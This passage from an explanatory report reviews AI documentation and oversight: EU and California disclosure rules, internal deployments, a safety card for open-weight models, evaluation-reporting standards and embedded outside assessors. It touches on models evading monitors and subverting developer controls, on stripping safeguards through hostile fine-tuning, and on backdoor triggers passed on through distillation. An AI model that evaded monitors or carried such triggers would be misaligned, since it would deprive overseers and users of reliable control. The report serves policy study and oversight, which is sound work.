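National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to Gao. The form's column for national authorities may therefore have few readers for now.

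The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Gao gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The postponed rules include the Act's articles on human oversight and robustness, properties that the form for general-purpose models leaves out. The duties in Article 53 stay in force.

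There is even less evidence from California, where nothing public seems to show that state officials have acted on a transparency report. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on serious incidents, which may give some idea of what developers have reported to it.

### Models used only inside a company

Most of these documents are due when a company releases a model. But companies often use a new model internally first, to write code, run experiments or help train the next model, and a card published on release day comes too late to inform anyone about that period. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

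It is unclear whether the EU AI Act applies to a model before it is placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. But the Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

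Both positions could hold for a model that the company eventually sells, if the sale brings the model's earlier history under the Act. They are harder to reconcile for a model that never leaves the company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act is product legislation and says there is no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. The October inquiry may require an answer, because it concerns what agents did outside their test environments.

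The code addresses some of this. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market.

SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. A large frontier developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't see how detailed they are.

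Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose. They propose 15 example questions in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the internal model differ from public ones? What share of the company's computing for running models goes to it? |
| Usage | Do models work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? |
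| Safeguards | Has the company tried to make the model fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? |

The usage questions are among the most concrete proposals for reporting on human control. A company could answer them with numbers every few months, and a sudden jump from hours to days would merit a regulator's attention. The share of reviewed changes is easier to inflate, since a company could truthfully report that experts reviewed 95 percent of changes even if each review took ten seconds. This is presumably why the proposal also asks how the changes were reviewed.

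Charnock and colleagues suggest updating benchmark scores after every major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Companies have several reasons to resist disclosure. Reporting a rise in internal computing could reveal a new training run to competitors and push them to speed up, and publishing details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. The proposed solution is to publish broad summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

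That division is sensible for most of the questions, and there is some evidence that outside review finds problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But nobody has tested whether a regulator could use the 15 answers to tell a safe internal deployment from a dangerous one. Charnock and colleagues also concede that a company may not want to reveal uses that would look bad, and a voluntary disclosure is most likely to omit those uses.

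A legal duty could address that problem. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring US companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A federal task force was then working out the government's relationship with AI developers. The proposal would give the federal government some of the information that California already collects privately.

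## A proposed safety card for open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model. Many of these models can qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. Chae and colleagues report that the few known models above California's computing threshold are closed. They audited 500 popular models on Hugging Face, then drafted a safety card for open-weight models and a licence with an attached use policy.

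### Why open weights need more documentation

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and undo mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have recalled in the same way once people had copies.

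Users can also switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model, and they can weaken its internal safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Casper and colleagues report that, in tests by outsiders, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some people then publish the modified models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags meaning that someone had removed the safeguards.

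A card that covers only the original release gives readers little information about many of the versions in use. Most developers of frontier open-weight models have not reported tests of modified versions. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

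Information also gets lost as models pass from one developer to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones were derived from which. When a derived model and its original both had cards, the derived model's card was about half as long on average. About 30 percent of the derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A shorter card isn't necessarily worse, since it can link to the original, but the original card's test results may no longer be true of the new model.

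### What the card contains

The card opens with a statement that it is a disclosure and not a guarantee. The developer then lists the model's name, type and size, the tools it can use (such as a web browser), and its intended and out-of-scope uses. The developer reports training compute in one of three bands, divided at the European and Californian thresholds, and ticks assumptions about deployment, for example that nobody will monitor use and that other people will fine-tune the model.

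**Lineage.** The developer names the exact version of the model they started from and states whether they trained it on more raw text, merged it with another model or changed its architecture. Much of this information already exists in some form. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) covers 191,375 Hugging Face repositories, collected mostly by searching for small or derived models, and 53.5 percent of them named an upstream model in their metadata. Some of the others may be original models with no upstream model to name.

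**Influence from other models.** A model can influence another without sharing any weights, by writing training examples, supplying answers for the new model to imitate, or grading the new model's answers during training (AI feedback). The developer lists each model used in these ways, ticks what it probably affected (such as abilities, style or refusals), and estimates its share of the training data. A separate box covers models that only judged test results. Lu and colleagues also recommend recording these roles separately, because a model named on a page may be a parent, a teacher, an evaluator or just a model used for comparison.

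**Safety training.** The developer marks where the feedback came from at each of seven stages, from training on example answers to filters added at the end. If an AI model gave feedback, the developer names it and estimates how many of its judgements people checked. The card also has entries for red teaming, including whether outside experts took part and whether red teaming continued after release.

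**Behaviour under misuse.** The developer reports how the model responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, requests framed as role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks. One sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The developer also gives the size of the test set and says whether people or a model judged the answers. A larger test set gives a more precise refusal rate. If the model refused 19 of 20 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 76 to 99 percent. If it refused 950 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 93 to 96 percent.

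This part also has tick-boxes for health, legal and financial advice, self-harm and child safety. The developer states whether they repeated the safety tests after fine-tuning, and how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards. The entry on effort would fill the gap that Casper and colleagues found. The template also has a blank for the most effective way to remove the safeguards. Publishing that method in detail seems unwise, because an honest reader would learn nearly as much from the effort required.

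Under "Known failures", the developer describes specific failures, lists what nobody has tested, and ticks boxes for "known unknowns", such as the influence of a closed model whose behaviour they can't fully characterise.

The remaining parts cover optional benchmarks, links to the use policy and licence, and a notice telling anyone who modifies the model that the findings apply only to this exact release. Later developers may refer to the original card but should not copy it word for word, and should repeat the safety tests after any significant change. Chae and colleagues designed the template to be compatible with the EU's Model Documentation Form, which covers safety in far less detail.

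### Why provenance ranks above benchmarks

Chae and colleagues call their design principles "heritage over capability", "provenance over benchmarks" and "operational over declarative". The first two overlap a lot, since both put a model's origins ahead of its scores. They reason that a model can pick up refusals, biases and blind spots from the models that helped train it. From scores alone, someone who builds on the model can't tell where these came from, or whether a fault in one closed model has spread to several open ones.

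Research on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", gives some support for disclosing which models generated the training data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students picked up a teacher's benchmark-related behaviour even when they trained only on number sequences the teacher had produced. A developer could inspect such data and find nothing connected to the benchmark. Disclosure also helps readers interpret scores. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Readers can notice this conflict of interest only if the developer names both the judge and the model that generated the data.

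But information about origins can also mislead. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that models trained on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe. A card that listed o1-mini as the source of the refusals would have looked reassuring, and only a test revealed the problem. Provenance is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. Chae and colleagues partly concede this by making benchmarks optional but strongly recommending that cards report behaviour under misuse.

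The influence entries could also be more exact. A single box covers learning from another model's written output and learning from its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. A reader worried about hidden behaviour would want a separate box for each. The distillation researchers also gave some teachers a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Students that learned from the teacher's written output inherited little of this behaviour, while students that learned from its logits could inherit substantially more.

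"Operational over declarative" means reporting what the model did under realistic misuse instead of making general statements about values such as fairness. This is the most useful of the principles, but the template does not follow it consistently. Many entries are checkboxes such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", with no threshold for how often the model must resist before the developer may tick the box.

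### An example

Suppose a small company releases Plover-8B, a chat model that answers pharmacy customers' questions in Spanish. It fine-tuned Plover from an open-weight model called Curlew-8B. A shortened card might contain these entries (all the names and numbers are invented):

| Part of the card | Entry for Plover-8B |
|---|---|
| Identity and uses | Chat model with 8 billion parameters and no tools; for general questions about medicines, not for diagnosis or choosing doses |
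| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Curlew-8B, version 2.1; no merging |
| Influence from other models | Model X, a closed commercial model, wrote 30,000 of the 40,000 training answers; pharmacists wrote the rest |
| Safety training | None added |
| Direct harmful requests | Plover refused 188 of 200 (94%); Curlew refused 194 (97%) |
| Escalation over several turns | Plover refused 104 of 200 (52%); Curlew refused 164 (82%) |
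| Test method | Model X judged the answers; staff checked 50 of them |
| Known failure | Sometimes gives an adult dose if the customer mentioned a child's age much earlier in the conversation |
| Not tested | Languages other than Spanish; behaviour after further fine-tuning |

A pharmacy chain that read only Curlew's card would expect Plover to refuse 82 percent of harmful requests after a gradual build-up, but it refuses about half. The company may have caused this without being reckless, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. If the company had tested only direct requests, it would have seen refusals drop by three percentage points and probably not worried. The chain could limit the length of conversations or add its own filter.

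The provenance entries also matter here because Model X both wrote most of Plover's training answers and judged the test. It may have scored Plover too generously, so the real gap could be wider. If someone later found a fault in version 2.1 of Curlew, Plover's users could see from the lineage entry that their model might have it too, which they could not learn from a benchmark score.

### The use policy and the licence

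A safety card only provides information and can't prohibit anything, so Chae and colleagues pair it with an acceptable use policy and a licence that makes the policy legally binding.

The most common open-source licences make this difficult. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* rules out any licence that stops people from using a program in "a specific field of endeavor", such as weapons research. Apache 2.0, the most common licence among the 500 models in the audit, grants broad rights without conditions on use. It also lists all the conditions for redistribution, and users do not have to accept it before they start. A developer who publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a list of banned uses on a website is trying to withdraw some of the permission the licence has already given.

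Alibaba does this with most of its Qwen models. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides such a policy, and note that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to. They found permissive licences on 61.4 percent of the 500 models. Any licence that relies on copyright has a further problem, because model weights may not be eligible for copyright.

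The proposed solution is a revised version of Apache 2.0. It includes a use policy borrowed from Meta's Llama 4, and the licensor can end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it. The licence covers intellectual property and other rights as well as copyright. Anyone who distributes a modified model must state prominently in its model card that they changed it. Anyone who trains and distributes a new model using the original or its outputs must put the original's name at the start of the new model's name, so some of the original's influence would be visible even without a model card.

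However, the draft requires later developers to copy only the attribution notices from the original card. A developer could credit Curlew and disclose the changes but still leave out every known failure. This gap is strange because the loss of safety information was one of the main reasons for the proposal. The revised licence would also no longer meet the open-source definition, so some developers would reject it on principle.

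It is also doubtful that people would obey the licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 percent of models labelled with common permissive licences lacked the required licence text. Of the applications built on models that did include their licence text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent kept the notice properly. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5 percent of steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses by switching to a permissive licence. If developers often ignore a short copyright notice, they may well ignore a requirement to keep part of a model card.

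Licences with use restrictions have not become the norm either. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), the best-known family, covered 24.0 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face in January 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024). *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) gives 12.1 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for open-source licences. The two RAIL figures may not count the same set of models, so they don't prove a decline.

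Use restrictions occasionally work. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a "Xi singing model", related to Xi Jinping, because its political use broke the licence of a component it was built from. The platform could act without going to court. The case also shows that a use clause can restrict things that have little to do with safety.

Chae and colleagues accept that courts will rarely enforce these licences. They would rely more on platforms to remove models, users to report misuse, and a requirement to acknowledge the safety card before downloading. Platform enforcement looks uneven so far. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face removed one model marketed for offensive hacking but left others with similar descriptions online.

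### Objections and replies

The most general objection comes from legal scholars. *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that compulsory disclosure fails to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harms those it is supposed to help. In a summary of their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

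Chae and colleagues answer that this criticism mostly concerns disclosures to consumers, such as privacy notices and nutrition labels, whereas model cards are for people with technical skills. They also argue that if voluntary documentation stays poor, governments may impose heavier rules.

The reply is partly right, because a developer choosing a model to build on has more reason to read its documentation than a shopper does. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also criticises Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book for ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. But professional readers can struggle too, as some of the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study did. Besides confused readers, Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the politics behind disclosure laws and the incentives of the people who have to disclose, and skilled readers don't remove either problem.

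The template's length makes this worse. Chae and colleagues warn against overloading cards and say they tried to keep the detail manageable, but the template has more than a hundred boxes and blanks. Individuals upload most of the models on Hugging Face, and few of these people seem likely to complete it. A single page listing the model's lineage, its changes in behaviour from the parent model and its known failures would probably get more use.

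Developers may also report selectively, because they want their models to look good. Chae and colleagues reply that all self-reporting has this problem, and that selective reporting becomes harder when the card, the policy and the licence have to agree. Agreement need not make it harder, because the same developer writes or chooses all three documents and can leave the same failure out of each. The template has an entry for whether the documents are consistent, but the developer fills that in too.

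Their other answer, outside checks, is much better and suits open weights particularly well, because anyone can download the model and repeat the tests. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers can also partly reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, so a developer who gives a false lineage risks getting caught. Influence through synthetic data would presumably be harder to detect, and a developer who had trained on a rival's outputs without permission would have a good reason to leave that entry blank. *Learning From the Best* (2026) suggests that platforms run simple checks for missing sections on limitations and intended use, though these would not detect false information.

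The replies are weakest on "safetywashing", which means using disclosures or metrics to make a model look safe while doing little to make it safer. Chae and colleagues agree that disclosure should aim at real safety outcomes, and write that they designed the template to reduce this risk. They don't explain how checkboxes with no minimum standard would do that. A developer could truthfully tick a box after trying only three role-play prompts. Chae and colleagues also suggest safety badges and more prominent placement for well-documented models. Unless someone checked the answers, a platform that gave badges for complete cards would be rewarding developers for filling in a form.

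Nobody has tested whether the template reduces misuse. For future work, Chae and colleagues propose comparing misuse rates over time between models with more and less detailed documentation, and running experiments on downstream developers. The comparison of misuse rates would be hard to interpret, because a developer who fills in a long safety card probably also takes more care in training the model.

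A card is also unlikely to deter someone who wants to strip out a model's safeguards. It is more likely to prevent accidents like Plover's, in which an honest developer weakens a model without realising it. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving two groups of developers the same base model, one with the safety card and one with an ordinary card. They would ask both groups to fine-tune the model for a product, then count how many developers in each group repeat the safety tests before release.

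## Proposals to report how safety tests were run

A developer can fill in every section of a card and still leave readers with a test result they can't judge. Suppose the card for an imaginary model called Tern reports that it "scored 58 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below our level of concern". A reader would probably conclude that Tern is worse at this than a trained biologist. With more detail, the same invented result looks quite different:

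| Detail | Entry for Tern |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the mistake in a written account of a routine biology experiment |
| Sample size | 120 questions, of which Tern answered 70 correctly |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 67 percent |
| Human baseline | Twelve biologists with PhDs averaged 64 percent |
| Safeguards in place | Tern's usual safety training; it refused 20 questions, which counted as wrong |
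| Effort to draw out ability | One attempt per question, with a standard prompt and no tools |
| Result that would have changed the decision | 64 percent or more |

Tern answered 100 questions and got 70 percent of them right, which is above both the biologists' average and the company's cut-off. Someone who found a way around the refusals might therefore get better help than the reported 58 percent suggests, though Tern's score across all the questions might perhaps be below 70 percent if the ones it refused were the hardest. Allowing several attempts per question, or a search tool, might raise the score further. Even the 58 percent doesn't clearly put Tern below the biologists, because its confidence interval includes their average of 64 percent. The company's decision may still have been right, but nobody could tell from the score alone.

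### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting how safety tests were run. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. After consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, they settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

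| Group | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker the test is about; scores that would rule the ability in or out; a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and time limits |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty; results under other conditions |
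| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and how long they had, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to study the results; any disagreements |

Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do. It matters because a model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed with better instructions or a calculator.

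Each criterion has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a stricter one, worth a full point. Tern's confidence interval would earn half a point, and the company would earn the full point if it also said how many times it ran the test. Stating that 64 percent would have changed the decision earns half a point. For the full point, the company must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider.

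STREAM also has a workable way to handle sensitive details. A company can leave out details that would help an attacker if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the card. It can also black out the sensitive parts of a sample question while still letting readers see how hard the question is. Information counts only if it appears in the card itself, so a human baseline reported only in the benchmark's original paper does not count. Few readers would look up that paper, which helps justify a rule that seems strict.

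McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting and shouldn't be used to judge whether a model is safe. A company could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test. For example, if an AI model graded the answers and nobody compared its grades with a human expert's, the company can still earn the full point by explaining why. This makes sense for a reporting standard, since the reader learns to be wary of the grades, but a high STREAM score would be misleading as evidence of safety.

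### What three 2025 reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write the standard, and the companies had published their reports before it existed.

For its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and for another only 8 of 22. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which is probably why Reed and colleagues count 23 for the combined reports. Sixteen of those 23 were partly met by at least one company, and eight were fully met by at least one, so the companies could improve their reports a lot by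 copying each other. But none gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

One of the omissions hid a real change in ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picked one answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier version might no longer distinguish between strong models.

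Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison favors the model. Anthropic's report included a private test of only 33 questions. A score near 50 percent on a test that short has a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. Without a sample question, readers also couldn't tell whether the test required planning or just recall.

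These reports describe models that are now well out of date, so they are weak evidence about the much longer cards of 2026. STREAM v1 also covers only one kind of test for one kind of risk. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but it does not cover red teaming or trials with human participants, which companies also use to decide whether to release a model.

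### Audit cards

Tern's fuller entry still omits who ran the test. Readers would reasonably trust the result less if the tester was a contractor that had access to the model for three days, could not switch off its safety training, and hoped for more work from the company.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for this information, which a developer could add to an existing card as a section. They drew the checklist from 25 earlier papers, then scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 per item for thoroughness.

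| Item | What to report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | Scope and goal of the test, and when its findings expire | 1.25 |
| How | Procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the evaluators could see and use; their time, computing and budget | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How evaluators were selected, who paid them, conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
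| Review | Independent checks; how to send corrections | 1.10 |

The checklist also asks evaluators to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. With those three included, the average was 0.86.

Only seven of the 20 reports covered access and resources. Three covered how the people involved were chosen or paid, but mostly for people hired for human baselines, not the evaluators. No report listed conditions that would invalidate its findings, such as further training of the model.

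Seven of the reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government AI institutes. By the paper's scores, these averaged about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports, but none earned a point for integrity. This gap matters most in outside evaluators' reports, because readers already know that a developer has an interest in its own results but can't guess what an outside evaluator agreed to.

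As with STREAM, evaluators earn points for openness. One who admits that nobody reviewed the report, and explains why, gets the full two points. But an evaluator can hide a conflict of interest by leaving it off the card, and Staufer and colleagues accept that readers would struggle to verify the entries. They also warn that the extra paperwork could burden small teams.

They interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Several said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. Policymakers tend to read the reports only at a high level, so the most careful readers are other evaluators. Of the 21 laws and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two required or recommended reporting what access evaluators had.

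### Evaluation Cards

STREAM and audit cards both depend on someone filling in more entries. *Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 proposal with separate views for researchers and other readers, relies mostly on existing records. Its software combines a community repository of test results, catalogues of models, and descriptions of benchmarks that a language model extracts from published documents. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

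Much of the work is matching names. One source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4", and two scores labelled "MATH" may come from different sets of problems. The software therefore records every score under up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite (a collection that reports several together), the benchmark, a part of it and the measure. In the paper's example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH is traced to accuracy on only the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

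The software then adds four signals:

- whether the record includes the settings someone would need to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score
- whether scores from different sources are comparable

Completeness is the share of expected fields that have any content. The median across the benchmarks is 10.7 percent, the equivalent of 3 filled fields out of 28. A field counts as filled even if its content is useless, so this measure has the same weakness as the fill rates from Hugging Face.

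At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer, was also missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. This figure may overstate the problem, because a record missing only one setting still counts as a failure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6 percent of the fields for these settings and developers had filled in none.

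Readers can also rarely compare results from different organisations, because only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Different settings, rather than mistakes, could explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this when the settings aren't reported.

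*Evaluation Cards* can't show whether a missing detail was never recorded or just never made public. It also deliberately leaves out testers' decisions, such as what they committed to beforehand, tried in pilot runs and changed halfway through, because these seldom appear in published documents. It suggests recording them elsewhere, for example in a preregistration. The software could therefore have flagged Tern's missing settings, but not that someone had moved the cut-off after seeing the score.

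### Checking a claim about a test

With these proposals in mind, a reader could check the claim about Tern in roughly this order:

1. Find the cut-off behind "below our level of concern", and whether the company set it before the test.
2. Compare the whole confidence interval, not just the score, with the cut-off and the human baseline.
3. Check which version of Tern took the test and how the company counted refusals.
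4. Look for another group's result on the same questions with the same settings.
5. If the model and the questions are both public, run the test again with more attempts and better tools.

The last step is the strongest check, and for an open-weight model it may take only an afternoon. It is usually impossible for the most worrying tests, because companies, with good reason, keep the questions private and may have tested a version of the model without safeguards, which outsiders can't get. Someone with access to the questions and the tested version has to do the checking for everyone else.

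### Assessors inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had worked with the company on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

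Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

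Within weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much redactions matter. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

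METR was allowed to disclose this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable because readers who know that the main evidence is missing can treat the conclusions with more caution, though they still can't check them. METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different view.

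An outside assessor can still correct a company's account. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a possibility that someone who read only Anthropic's report would have missed.

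### Assessors inside OpenAI

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers, but when the finding is that a test was poor, it mainly delays bad news.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, and METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's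 own researchers, so its work is the least like an audit.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe how the pilots will work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
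| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Length | Not stated | Six weeks | Four months |
| Redactions | Narrow, preset categories | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | None stated | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
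| May explain the effect of limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo's rule about conversations could significantly limit what readers learn. If an engineer mentions that a monitor often fails, Apollo has to find separate evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm the problem. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers may not learn what the problem was.

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public won't see the results of testing it. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the full, unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI does have to approve the staff. Transluce published these terms before starting, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These disclosures cover much of what Staufer and colleagues found missing from earlier evaluations.

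OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary. Both reactions seem fair. The pilots could well produce useful findings, but a company that decides what assessors may see can steer them away from a problem even if it redacts nothing.

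### From pilots to audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a more permanent arrangement in January. It calls for independent auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using non-public information, and to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, security and decision-making. An audit of model testing alone could miss weak security that would let someone steal the model.

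Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best existing practice when they wrote, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors need more access, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the organisation. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

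By that description, METR's new access at Anthropic looks like a step towards level 2, while the OpenAI pilots seem closer to level 1. Stating the level on a model card would be useful because "independently assessed" could mean three days with a finished model or months of access to training records, and readers now have to find the assessor's announcement to tell which.

Under the proposal, audit findings would come with conditions and would lapse if those conditions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model. Companies could publish redacted reports and give the full versions to their boards and sometimes to regulators. To discourage weak audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be similar to the US body that oversees the accountants of public companies.

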